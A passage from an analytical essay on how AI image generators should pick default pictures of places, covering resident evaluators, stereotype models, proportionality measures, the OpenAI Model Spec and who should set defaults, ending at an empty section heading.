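Living in a country doesn't make someone a competent judge of everything in it. One of the Swiss pictures showed a person in lederhosen, the leather shorts of Bavaria in southern Germany. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the only German-speaking one gave it 1. The German speaker was right about the clothes but was outvoted. On a question of fact, one well-informed objection should prompt a check, whatever the average score.

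Residents are also better at spotting what never happens than at estimating how common something is. The Pakistani participant who objected to the beards cited the workshop itself, where several men had little or no beard, but seven of the 11 people there were aged 18 to 24. The woman who objected to the boating also claimed that no woman in rural Punjab covers her head any more, which many women there would probably dispute. Both were reporting honestly on the people they know, but a household survey is a better way to estimate shares of a population.

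The people in these studies aren't typical residents. In the 2025 workshops, 31 of the 37 participants had studied at university level and 30 were under 35. None of the 11 Sri Lankans gave their region as the Northern or Eastern Province, where much of the country's Tamil minority lives. Four of the 11 Pakistanis came from Gilgit-Baltistan, which has about 1% of the population, and none came from Sindh, the province that contains Karachi. Including small groups on purpose is a good way to find faults that the majority would miss, but it means that counting participants' opinions doesn't show how common those opinions are among residents. The 2023 study required English, and 17 of its 36 participants were academic researchers.

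Qadri and colleagues answer that they wanted to learn how people judge pictures, not to generalise to whole countries. They think others can test whether the same five kinds of judgement apply elsewhere. They add that the difficulty of scaling up such work is itself a finding, because there is no single correct way to show a society. The first reply is convincing, because even one Dalit academic is enough to establish that a kind of fault exists. The second is less helpful to someone choosing a default for millions of users, who needs to know how many people share an objection as well as what it is.

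Another difficulty is that people who have moved abroad may judge pictures of their home country differently from those who still live there. Irish evaluators living abroad reacted more strongly to the Guinness in the pictures than those in Ireland, because it reminded them of remarks they had put up with from foreigners. They may be less able to judge what an Irish kitchen looks like now, but they know more about how such pictures affect the way others treat them. Of the three Nigerian evaluators, only one, a woman, still lived in Nigeria. She found a picture of "a person in Nigeria" demeaning and unsatisfactory, while the two men were satisfied with it. Nigeria's low rate of demeaning pictures, 3%, is therefore based mostly on the opinions of people who had left.

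Minorities within a community can also be left out at a later stage. Johnson and colleagues dropped any criterion that participants seriously disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it. Red tape often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind, so the dropped criterion concerned a minority among blind people. The researchers acknowledge that their method risks repeating dominant views, and suggest further discussion or measures that allow more than one right answer. Recruiting narrower groups doesn't fully solve the problem. Qadri and colleagues argued in 2023 that every community has its own insiders and outsiders, and that dividing communities more finely can hide the inequalities within each part.

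Residents' judgments can also reflect pride. One Ugandan evaluator complained that foreigners who saw the pictures would not want to visit, which could harm the economy. Even if that is true, an accurate picture of a traffic jam could have the same effect. The complaint that Kampala doesn't consist of thatched huts is about accuracy and should be recorded separately. Some communities openly ask for more than accuracy. Blind people in Kenya wanted pictures of blind students at school and in careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. British participants preferred pictures of braille notetakers with braille keyboards, though many real ones have ordinary keyboards.

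*Community Scorers* measures such wishes, which it calls "preferred representation". This is a reasonable aim for an organisation that commissions pictures of its own members, but it becomes a problem when a preference is mistaken for a report of what a place is like. Asking two separate questions would reduce the confusion: "Could you see this near your home?" and "Would you be content for strangers to see this as your home?" A banker in Ikoyi and a trader in Makoko might give opposite answers to the first question about the same picture of a Lagos street, and both could be telling the truth. Their ability to judge the picture does not settle whether either should have authority over the default.

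## Choosing a standard for a good default

A developer could ask both the banker and the trader, count every street in Lagos and still not know which picture to show until somebody decides what a good default should achieve. Six standards are plausible, and people who argue about a default are often applying different ones, as the Pakistani participants did when they argued about electricity poles.

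| Standard | A default meets it if |
|---|---|
| Recognisable | The user can tell which place the picture shows |
| Typical | It shows things that are common in the place |
| Proportionate | Many pictures together match the mix of scenes there |
| Endorsed | Residents accept it as a picture of where they live |
| Fitted to purpose | It suits what the user wants the picture for |
| Corrective | It counters false impressions that earlier pictures left |

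### Why recognisable and typical pictures differ

When a user names a town, a picture of a street that could be anywhere is disappointing. Including a recognisable feature of the town shows the user that the system took the place name into account, and lets viewers identify the place without a caption. But the features people recognise a place by are often rare there.

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain why with a model based on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. When people think about a group, the features that come to mind first are those with the highest ratio

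$$\frac{\text{frequency in the group}}{\text{frequency in a comparison group}}.$$

Florida's residents have a reputation for being elderly, although only about 17% of them are, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. People associate Florida with old age because the elderly are the age group whose share of the population differs most from the rest of the United States. Similarly, people associate the Irish with red hair because it is rarer elsewhere, even though only about 10% of Irish people have it.

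Suppose that snow appears in 35% of street scenes in a northern country and 5% of those elsewhere, a ratio of 7. Apartment blocks appear in 50% of the country's scenes and 45% of those elsewhere, a ratio of only about 1.1. People think of snow when they picture the country, even though apartment blocks are more typical of it.

One version of the model also predicts how wrong people's beliefs will be. If a feature's true share is *p* and its share elsewhere is *q*, the share that people believe is

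$$p^{*}=\frac{p\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\theta}}{p\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\theta}+(1-p)\left(\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)^{\theta}},$$

where *θ* is the strength of the distortion. At *θ* = 0, beliefs are accurate. At *θ* = 1, people would believe that 85% of the country's scenes contain snow and 55% contain apartment blocks. They would be nearly right about the apartment blocks and badly wrong about the snow, though snow really is more common there than elsewhere. Bordalo and colleagues call this a "kernel of truth".

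The ratio depends on the comparison group. People in a neighbouring country with just as much snow but apartment blocks in only 10% of scenes would find the snow unremarkable (a ratio of 1) and the apartment blocks distinctive (a ratio of 5). Whether a picture is recognisable therefore depends on who is looking at it. Bordalo and colleagues confirmed the effect in a laboratory by describing a group of everyday objects next to a comparison group. When they changed only the comparison group, participants' estimates for the first group shifted towards whatever had become distinctive. The model doesn't account for people also remembering what they have seen often, and it doesn't predict which features they will consider.

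The model describes human beliefs, but many image generators include a step with a similar form. While removing noise from a picture, the generator makes one prediction that uses the request and another that ignores it, then exaggerates the difference between them. Developers use this step, called guidance, because it makes the pictures fit the request better. Guidance roughly multiplies each picture's probability by a power of the same kind of ratio, with pictures in general as the comparison group. A generator could therefore draw too much snow even if it learned from a perfectly proportionate collection.

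A group's most recognisable trait is sometimes also typical of it. Blond hair is common among Swedes and rarer elsewhere, so the stereotype of Swedes as blond is fairly accurate. Bordalo and colleagues prove that this happens when two groups have opposite rankings of types by frequency, so that the most common type in one is the rarest in the other. If the rankings are the same, the most common type cannot be the most distinctive one for both groups. Towns mostly fit this second case. Ordinary residential streets are probably the most common scene in nearly every town, so they can't set each town apart.

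The typical standard shows a user who knows nothing about a town what they would most likely see there. But it makes places look alike, because features common in one place are often common in others. Combining common features can also produce an unusual scene. If half of a town's streets have apartment blocks, 60% have trees and 70% have parked cars, and these features occur independently, only 21% of the streets have all three.

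Small official details offer a partial solution. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that institutions regulate how some objects look, even when a request leaves them unspecified. Their example is "a man counting money in a car", where the banknotes, the number plate and the side of the steering wheel all depend on the country. A country's number plates are on most cars there and hardly any elsewhere, so they are both typical and distinctive. Road signs and bus stops often are too. A default that got these details right could identify a place without adding a monument, at least for viewers who recognise them.

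### Proportion across many pictures

The proportionate standard applies to a whole set of pictures, so it needs a way to compare two mixes. Suppose that 60% of an invented town's streets are residential, 30% are shopping streets and 10% have a view of its famous tower. A generator shows these in 10%, 20% and 70% of its pictures. The total variation distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the differences:

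$$d=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|=\tfrac12(50+10+60)=60\text{ percentage points}.$$

The sum is halved because each picture that moves from one category to another changes two shares. The result means that at least 60 of every 100 pictures would have to show a different kind of street for the two mixes to match. The distance ranges from 0, when the mixes match exactly, to 100, when they have no category in common.

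Small samples inflate the distance. Even a generator that followed the town's mix exactly would, by chance, score about 11 points on average in a test of 20 pictures and about 3 in a test of 320. The measure also counts every mistake equally, so replacing a residential street with a shopping street adds as much to the score as replacing it with a desert. An auditor who wants the desert to count for more can use the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how different the categories are.

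A single picture can't be proportionate, because its mix is 100% one kind of street. In the invented town, a residential street comes closest, at 40 points from the true mix, but a generator that always chose it would never show the other 40% of the town's streets. Combining the houses, the shops and the tower in one picture would be worse, because such a street may not exist. A generator can match the true mix only over many requests, by choosing the kind of street at random with the right probabilities. Even then, a user who asks for four pictures would see all three kinds only about 22% of the time.

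The main attraction of proportion is that it stops any one choice of what to show from dominating. A famous tower, for example, can still appear without taking over. An auditor can also check proportion with a formula, which isn't possible for a standard such as good taste. But the formula's precision is misleading, because somebody has to choose the target mix.

Sampling the town by length of road might give the 60/30/10 mix, while sampling by where people are at noon might give 25/65/10. If a generator's pictures split 30/60/10, they are 30 points from the first mix and 5 from the second, so the same pictures could fail an audit based on the first and pass one based on the second. Choosing between the samples means deciding whether a town consists mainly of its streets or of its people, which can't be settled with a survey.

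The choice of time period raises the same problem. If a flood has damaged half the town's streets, a mix based on this month would show mud in half the pictures, while one based on a ten-year average would show hardly any. A journalist might want the first and the mayor the second. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to proportional outputs from language models, which is that a common answer appears often even when it is harmful. An image generator with accurate proportions could likewise keep repeating a scene that feeds contempt for the people in it.

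### Endorsement, purpose and correction

Residents have a special claim to judge a default because they notice mistakes that a count would miss, and because strangers will treat them according to such pictures. But the workshops showed that residents disagree, and their approval can reflect pride as well as accuracy. The rule for combining their opinions also matters. If 70% of residents accept a picture of the new shopping centre and 60% accept one of the old market, always picking the more popular picture would mean never showing the market. Excluding anything a few people disliked could leave only parks and clean façades.

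Fitting the picture to the user's purpose seems to avoid much of this conflict. A film designer planning a flood scene needs a flooded street, and a parent explaining where grandmother lives needs something like her actual street. Neither picture has to represent the whole town. But short requests usually don't state a purpose. A system can guess it from what it knows about the user, but it may then show monuments to visitors and side streets to residents, leaving both with the picture they already had. People can also use purpose to excuse almost any distortion, such as leaving out potholes to promote a town.

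The corrective standard starts from what viewers already believe. Suppose someone thinks 85% of scenes in the northern country contain snow, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten pictures. Ten new pictures with snow in the true proportion of 35% would lower their estimate only to 60%. Ten pictures with no snow at all would lower it to 42.5%, still above the true figure. A default that is accurate on its own can therefore leave people with a false belief for a long time.

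But correction works by showing too little of something real. A child with no earlier impression of the country would see ten snowless pictures and learn something false. The developer would also have to know what each viewer believes and decide when to stop correcting. If a generator stopped drawing the poorer parts of Lagos to make up for years of pictures of poverty, it would also hide the residents of Makoko. This standard makes most sense when there is good evidence of a specific false impression, such as the belief that most Aboriginal Australians live in huts. It can then guide the choice among accurate pictures without adding inaccurate ones.

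### Showing a range, steering and matching a mix

Developers have faced a similar problem with questions on which people's values differ. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a language model could be pluralistic, meaning able to represent different values and perspectives. Each suggests a different design for pictures of places.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For the invented town, such a model would always return three pictures, one of each kind of street. Hutchinson and colleagues had already suggested a diverse set of images as one way to handle an underspecified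 request. Their other suggestion, a visually ambiguous image, could work for a doorway or a close-up of a pavement but is hard to apply to a whole street.

Showing the range guarantees variety, but it gives a rare scene as much space as a common one. Three pictures with equal weight are about 27 points from the town's true mix. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this false balance in text and suggest showing how much support each answer has. A caption such as "about one street in ten looks like this" would do the same for a picture. Someone must still decide which scenes are reasonable enough to include.

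A steerable model can follow a particular perspective or attribute when asked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats both cultural alignment and personalisation as examples of steering. A user could ask for the town on an ordinary weekday, or as a teenager there might photograph it. Steering gives the user the most control and suits the purpose standard well, but the model still needs a default for when the user gives no direction. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad attributes can hide the differences among the people they describe. A prompt such as "as a Nigerian would see it" could easily bring back the costumes and markets that the user was trying to avoid.

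A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This resembles the proportionate standard, but Sorensen and colleagues mean the distribution of people's answers, whereas the 60/30/10 mix describes streets. If researchers asked 100 residents to choose one picture of their town, 80 might choose the tower. A generator that showed the tower 80% of the time would match the residents' choices but misrepresent the town's streets. A developer who promises a "representative" default should specify whether it represents people's choices or the streets.

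Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, but don't claim to have an answer. They also object to tuning a model to average human preferences, because this treats disagreement as noise. For pictures of a place, an average over millions of users would probably reflect mostly the preferences of people who have never been there.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

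OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wanted its models to behave. Under this October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced, a model that received an unclear request was supposed to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it could, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It was also supposed to assume that users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. Asking every user which part of Pisa they had in mind would probably count as trivial.

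The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, summarises the new guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) as saying that the model should cover all the possibilities if a question is ambiguous, and seek clarification as needed. OpenAI also warns in the new text against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

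A new part of the Spec covers context, such as memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, the model should not use context merely because it is available. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority, and the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. For example, someone who once asked for a picture of the Leaning Tower shouldn't get it in every later picture of Italy.

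These rules favour some of the six standards. Covering the possibilities means showing a range, and using context carefully helps identify the user's purpose. If a teacher has spent the conversation writing a worksheet on everyday life in Italy, that context helps show what an image of "a street in Pisa" is for. Disclosing assumptions would help with all six, since "I've shown a residential street on a weekday" lets the user see what the system chose and what to change. Hidden prompt revision keeps that information from the user.

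However, the rules don't determine which street to show when there is no context. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A street in a named town is an unusual difficult case because a poor guess does almost no harm to one user, but repeating it for millions of people does. A model that considers only the effects within a single conversation will miss this harm. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model not to avoid topics in ways that could shut out some viewpoints "if repeated at scale". The same reasoning would apply to leaving out most of a town.

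Developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose a standard for their own products. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. A textbook publisher could therefore tell its system to prefer typical scenes. Constantin also reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so an auditor still has to test what they produce.

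### A textbook, a poster and a street in Pisa

Pisa, an Italian city of about 90,000 people, is famous for its leaning tower. The table applies the six standards to three requests: an illustration for a school textbook chapter on daily life there, a travel poster for the city, and just "a street in Pisa".

| Standard | Textbook | Travel poster | "A street in Pisa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | Helps pupils place the city, but the tower would distract from daily life | Essential, so the tower belongs | Confirms that the system understood, but favours the tower |
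| Typical | The best choice for a single picture | Could advertise many Italian cities | The best single guess at what a visitor would find |
| Proportionate | Achievable with several captioned pictures | Hardly relevant to one poster | Achievable only over many requests |
| Endorsed | Useful for catching errors and insults | Useful, though residents may like flattery | Rules out scenes that residents find absurd |
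| Fitted to purpose | Calls for details pupils can compare with their own town | Calls for the tower in good light | Gives no guidance without context |
| Corrective | Strong if pupils know only the tower | Weak, because posters are openly selective | A reason to leave the tower out of most pictures |

The poster is the easiest case because viewers know it's an advertisement and don't expect to learn from it how most people in Pisa live. The tower is the right subject, but its surroundings still need to look like Pisa.

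The textbook needs more care because pupils have less reason to doubt it and may have few other pictures to compare it with. It also has room for several pictures, so a publisher could show a residential street, a shopping street and the tower, with captions explaining how common each is. Residents could check the details before printing. The textbook can meet most of the standards at once if the publisher chooses the pictures as a set.

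The bare request is the hardest because the system has to choose without knowing the purpose and often returns only one picture. There are good reasons to prefer an ordinary street. Users who want the tower almost certainly know it exists and can easily ask for it, while those who have only ever seen the tower may not know what else to ask for or notice that anything is missing. Asking doesn't always work either, as Dai and colleagues found when they requested the opposite of Qwen-Image's stereotypes. But some users will think an ordinary street looks like a failure, and a company that tunes its generator on their ratings will feel pressure to go back to showing the tower.

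Some improvements don't require a choice among the standards. Sorensen and colleagues recommend scoring a system on several objectives separately, and use the economics term "Pareto improvement" for a change that raises at least one score and lowers none. If a picture of Pisa has Spanish shop signs, replacing them with Italian ones should be such an improvement. Replacing the tower with apartment blocks is not, because it makes the picture more typical but less recognisable. Combining the scores into a single quality score would hide that trade-off in the weight given to each.

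For the bare request, a reasonable compromise is for the system to choose the kind of street at random in proportion to a published mix, include details such as number plates and signs that identify the country, and state its assumptions in a caption. If Pisa had the invented town's mix, about one user in ten would still get an image of the tower. The caption could include the fact that most of the city's streets have no view of it.

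## Deciding who sets the default

Somebody has to choose the mix of scenes, even if the mix is published. In a hypothetical historic town, three groups disagree about what a generator should show for "a street" there. The tourist board wants the old quarter, with its arcades and hotels. Most residents live outside the old quarter and want ordinary streets. A minority that makes up 5% of the population lives in a district that no postcard shows, and its members want to be visible at all. Matching the mix to the population wouldn't help them much, because a user who asked for four pictures would still have an 81% chance of seeing none of their district (0.95⁴).

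The developer, the user, the government, the residents or an independent body could set the default. Each has some claim to do so, but none knows everything the decision requires.

### The developer and the user

The developer can't avoid deciding. If it does nothing, the town's default will depend on what the generator's training pictures happened to show and what its raters happened to prefer, quite possibly the old quarter. But the developer's staff probably know little about any one town. Experts in the workshops run by Kiden and colleagues wanted companies to hire cultural experts instead of only consulting them. That would help with a country, but no company could hire an expert for every town.

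A developer also wants satisfied users, few scandals and access to large markets. A handsome picture of the old quarter helps satisfy users, while the minority is too small to affect the company's income. Outsiders can hold a developer to account more easily if it publishes its rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI hopes for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". A published mix for the town would give the minority a specific figure to contest and an auditor something to check the pictures against, but it wouldn't give either of them the power to change the mix.

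Users have the best claim to decide about their own pictures, since they know what the pictures are for. But they may know nothing about the town, and they can't ask for the minority's district if they have never heard of it. No one holds users responsible for a default they didn't notice, even when they post the picture for thousands to see. Their claim is a good reason to make defaults easy to override, but it doesn't determine what to show people who haven't asked for anything in particular.

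Image generators could use location settings to choose a default without asking the user. This could help when a request names no place, because a user in Nairobi might then get a Kenyan kitchen. It helps much less when the request names a town, because the generator can't tell from the user's location what the image is for. A resident may be designing a brochure, a foreigner may be studying housing, and an emigrant may want the street where she grew up.

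### Governments and tourist boards

An elected government can claim to act for everyone in a country, including people who never use AI, and voters can remove it. Its statistics office also has population figures for each district, which a proportionate default may require. A tourist board knows which pictures attract visitors, but its job is narrower. It wants visitors to spend money, so it has little reason to promote the minority's district. Residents can usually influence the board only through the officials who fund or appoint it.

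Tourist boards have so far responded to generated images mostly by using them in advertisements. Jordan's board based a campaign on Midjourney's "imagine" command. Its agency, Adpro, explains in Ads of the World's *#ExperienceJordAIn* that the board had rebranded the country in 2021 to shake off its image as a "history lesson". According to *JTB smartly uses trend of AI generated images in a new campaign*, a press release in Jordan News, the videos present the Dead Sea, Petra and Wadi Rum as if AI had imagined them, then reveal that they are real places. The campaign therefore still featured an ancient city, Petra, despite the board's effort to change the country's image. A generator that followed this campaign would show landmarks and deserts and leave out the streets of Amman, where many Jordanians live.

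In 2023 the Vienna Tourist Board published AI-generated cats in the styles of Gustav Klimt and Egon Schiele. It argued that such artists had made AI art possible, and invited people to see the originals in the city's museums. The board's director, Norbert Kettner, told Artnet News that Viennese Modernism lives on through the algorithms behind AI images. He was claiming credit for the pictures, which is a separate matter from whether a generated street looks like Vienna.

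Digital Tourism Think Tank's *Training AI on Visual Styles* also describes a Lithuanian campaign in which designers used many photographs of the country to make surreal posters with Midjourney. It advises tourism boards to turn their own photographs into illustrations in a consistent style, because generic AI pictures could damage trust in a destination. These methods help a board control its own advertising, but they don't change what other people get when they ask an image generator for "a street in Vienna", though they might if the campaign pictures end up in training data.

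Governments can gain more influence over the default by negotiating with a developer. OpenAI (2025) planned ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase of its OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* reports that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us", and describes a pilot for students in Estonia that uses local curricula. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 are working on a version of ChatGPT suited to the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates. A similar agreement could cover pictures of streets as well as curricula and dialects.

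A country can also build its own model, though this doesn't guarantee a local default. The Chinese generators that Seo and colleagues tested had much the same American-looking default as the others.

### Residents and Indigenous peoples

Residents know their streets and have to live with what strangers think of the place. They also have their own interests, such as pride, property prices or a wish for fewer tourists. A workshop participant is accountable to nobody, while an organisation may have members who can complain or replace its leader.

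The disability groups in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* worked through such organisations. Each group arranged its photographs under three to five themes that mattered to members, such as education and employment. A developer could use the scorer trained on a group leader's ratings to filter training data or block pictures in a finished product. The group's influence would still depend on the developer agreeing to use the scorer. Experts in Kiden's workshops also worried that communities could lose control of cultural data once they shared it.

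It is harder to find a leader with the authority to speak for a town than for an organisation. People join an organisation because they share a purpose, but the hotelier and the minority family in a town have in common only that they live there.

Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, tried to include many groups at once. Over two years, 30 community organisations in Montreal helped develop a collection of generated pictures of public spaces. They contributed 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. Mushkani used the collection's 37,710 comparisons between pairs of pictures to tune Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, towards the preferred pictures. Residents then gave 2,100 judgements of the results, of which 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral.

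The tuned model therefore won 70% of the judgements that took a side, but only a third of the total. A neutral answer might mean that both pictures were good, both were bad or the difference didn't matter. Mushkani argues that a city should treat the many neutral answers as a reason for more discussion rather than force them into a preference. The project also aimed at inclusive public spaces, so its pictures show what people would like a street to be. Using them as a default for "a street in Montreal" could make the city look more inclusive than it is.

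Indigenous peoples have a different kind of claim. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes Indigenous nations, which hold collective rights, from other Indigenous groups and organisations, which have an interest but no inherent sovereignty. If the minority in the historic town were an Indigenous people, it could claim authority, through representatives it had chosen, over how its own heritage appears, and the other residents couldn't simply outvote it. That authority wouldn't extend to the tourist board's arcades.

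### What existing instruments grant

Four international texts are relevant to the dispute: the United Nations' *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007); the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on the Value of Cultural Heritage for Society* (2005), usually called the Faro Convention; UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021; and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019).

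| Text | Legal form | Who is supposed to act |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration | General Assembly resolution, not a treaty | Mainly states |
| Faro Convention | Treaty that creates no enforceable rights | States that ratify it |
| UNESCO recommendation | Recommendation that states apply voluntarily | States, with ethical guidance for companies |
| CARE principles | Principles from an Indigenous-led network | Institutions that hold or use Indigenous data |

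None of the four texts binds a developer's choice of default. A state could write parts of them into its own law, and that law might bind a company, but the minority couldn't use the texts themselves in court to demand a different picture.

Article 15 of the UN Declaration gives Indigenous peoples a right to the dignity and diversity of their cultures, histories and aspirations, "which shall be appropriately reflected in education and public information". The word "aspirations" supports an objection to pictures that show a people only in its past. The article clearly covers a textbook illustration but may not cover a picture in a private chat. Its specific duties, such as combating prejudice, fall on states. Under Article 16, states must ensure that state-owned media reflect Indigenous diversity but need only encourage private media to do so, a distinction that seems relevant to AI companies.

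Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control and protect their cultural heritage, including designs and visual arts, and their intellectual property in that heritage. Here too, states must take measures to protect the right. Article 31 applies more clearly to a generator that imitates a people's designs than to one that leaves out their streets. In Leaver and Srdarov's ChatGPT picture of an Aboriginal Australian's house, it would apply mainly to the dot painting in the sky, and Article 15 to the hut.

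A minority that isn't Indigenous can't rely on either article, but it might qualify as a "heritage community" under the Faro Convention. The term covers people who value specific aspects of cultural heritage and want, "within the framework of public action", to sustain them and pass them on. They don't have to live nearby or share an ancestry, so the hoteliers could qualify for the old quarter, and residents of a 1960s estate for the estate. States that join the convention commit to taking each community's values into account, encouraging everyone to participate in presenting heritage, and setting up conciliation when communities disagree. All three sides could use the convention to argue that they should be heard, but it doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

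The UNESCO recommendation comes closest to addressing developers. It calls on everyone involved in AI, including companies, to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing biased outcomes, and it calls for an effective remedy when discrimination occurs. It also encourages states to work with technology companies so that algorithmic recommendations make local content easier to find. The tourist board could cite that passage as readily as the minority could, because images of the old quarter are also local content.

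The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under authority to control, Indigenous peoples determine how they and their lands "are represented and identified within data". Under ethics, data shouldn't stigmatise them or portray them in terms of deficit. These principles fit training photographs and captions well. Their application to a newly generated picture is less direct, although Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data broadly enough to include information that other people produce about Indigenous territories.

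In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance calls the CARE principles a minimum standard and gives priority to each people's own rules where these exist. It also wants institutions to apply the principles to data they have already collected. For an image generator, that could mean going back through billions of pictures, many with captions that name no place or people.

### Independent standard-setters

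An independent body doesn't make money from image generators or tourism. It can know a lot about measurement and procedure, but it would need residents to tell it what belongs in the town. It mainly wants its standard adopted, so it may hesitate to offend the companies that would adopt it. Those companies can also afford to send someone to every meeting, which the minority can't. Publishing drafts, objections and sources of funding would make the companies' influence easier to spot.

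The CARE principles show how a standard can gain influence without legal force. Indigenous and allied researchers drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, then sent them to Indigenous networks, leaders and scholars for comment. Carroll and colleagues list the Smithsonian Institution and the Research Data Alliance among the organisations that were adopting them. Both handle collections or research data, where someone decides how to label and share each item. No one makes that decision for each image a generator produces by default, so a standard for defaults would have to specify who is responsible.

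A standard-setter would do better to regulate how developers choose a default than to choose the pictures itself. It could require every developer to publish their mix, name the people they consulted and answer complaints, without requiring every town to look alike. UNESCO already recommends that AI systems be auditable and traceable.

Such a rule could divide up the decision for the historic town. The statistics office would supply the shares of people and streets, residents would reject impossible details, and the tourist board would contribute accurate pictures of the old quarter. Somebody would still have to decide how much extra visibility the minority should get. To give a user who sees four pictures an even chance of seeing the minority's district, a generator would have to show it in about 16% of pictures, more than three times the minority's share of the population. Statistics can't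 determine whether that is fair. The developer would have to decide after a public consultation, publish its reasons and let an outside auditor test the result.

A city has more control over systems it buys. Mushkani proposes contract terms that cover disclosure, access for auditors and periodic renewal. These could work for a planning department's image generator, but they wouldn't affect a chatbot that a tourist uses at home.

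### Contested territories

Number plates and road signs are usually a harmless way to show which country a street is in, but in Simferopol, the main city of Crimea, choosing them means taking a side. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and the UN General Assembly regards it as Ukrainian. Showing Russian plates in a generated street would match what a passer-by sees, but could help make the annexation look normal. Ukrainian plates would match the legal position but misrepresent how the street looks now.

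The four instruments don't settle this. Article 46 of the UN Declaration rules out using the Declaration to authorise actions that would impair the territorial integrity of sovereign states, but it doesn't determine which state a territory belongs to. UNESCO recommends respect for national sovereignty in the use of data, which is little help when two governments claim sovereignty over the same place. Under the Faro Convention, states undertake to recognise the value of heritage on territory under their jurisdiction "regardless of its origin". That could protect a minority's buildings, but only if it is already clear which state has jurisdiction.

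When two governments dispute a place, a third group can also be overlooked. Crimean Tatars, whom Ukraine recognises as an Indigenous people, call the city Aqmescit. Article 13 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives such groups the right to keep their own place names, so a system that didn't recognise the prompt "a street in Aqmescit" would fail them whichever government's plates it drew.

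Some online maps draw disputed borders differently for viewers in different countries. This placates each government, but it hides the dispute from the people who most need to know about it. An image generator can avoid the problem more easily, because a picture of a street doesn't have to show where the border is. The generator can leave out flags, uniforms and legible plates unless the user asks for them, and a caption can mention the dispute. The language of shop signs is harder to avoid. Current photographs are the best guide to it, provided the caption gives their date.

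### Residents who disagree

More discussion may not produce a single answer. In Mushkani's smaller studies, Montreal residents agreed more about some visible qualities of streets than about social ones such as inclusivity. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but disagreements remained.

Voting can fail too. Suppose that the historic town has three blocs of equal size, with these preferences:

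| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders in the old quarter | Old quarter | Ordinary streets | Minority's district |
| Residents of the outer estates | Ordinary streets | Minority's district | Old quarter |
| The minority and its allies | Minority's district | Old quarter | Ordinary streets |

Two of the three blocs prefer the old quarter to ordinary streets, two prefer ordinary streets to the minority's district, and two prefer the minority's district to the old quarter. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. If the town votes on two of the pictures and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever arranges the votes chooses the default.

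A town that needs only one poster can't avoid this problem, but a generator makes many pictures, so the blocs can bargain over shares of them and each can get some. Mushkani also proposes keeping a log of disagreements, which would let a later group see what the losing side objected to and reopen the decision if the town changed.

### Places with no organised voice

Carroll and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures. If each had a library of 400 photographs, like those of the disability groups, the total would be about 2 million pictures, far fewer than the 1.3 billion image–text pairs that Mage-Flow's developers kept. Finding people with the time and authority to choose the photographs and rate the results would be harder than storing the pictures. Even among the three disability groups, one didn't provide the full set of ratings, and its scorer was unreliable.

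Most towns have no organisation with a mandate to decide how image generators should show them. If developers listened only to such organisations, defaults would improve for the towns that have one and stay as they are elsewhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance suggests the CARE principles as a starting point for Indigenous communities without their own data rules. Other places also need a fallback, such as official statistics combined with photographs from randomly chosen streets. A developer or a public fund could then pay a random sample of residents, including people who would never volunteer for a workshop, to look for mistakes.

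### Governments that want people unseen

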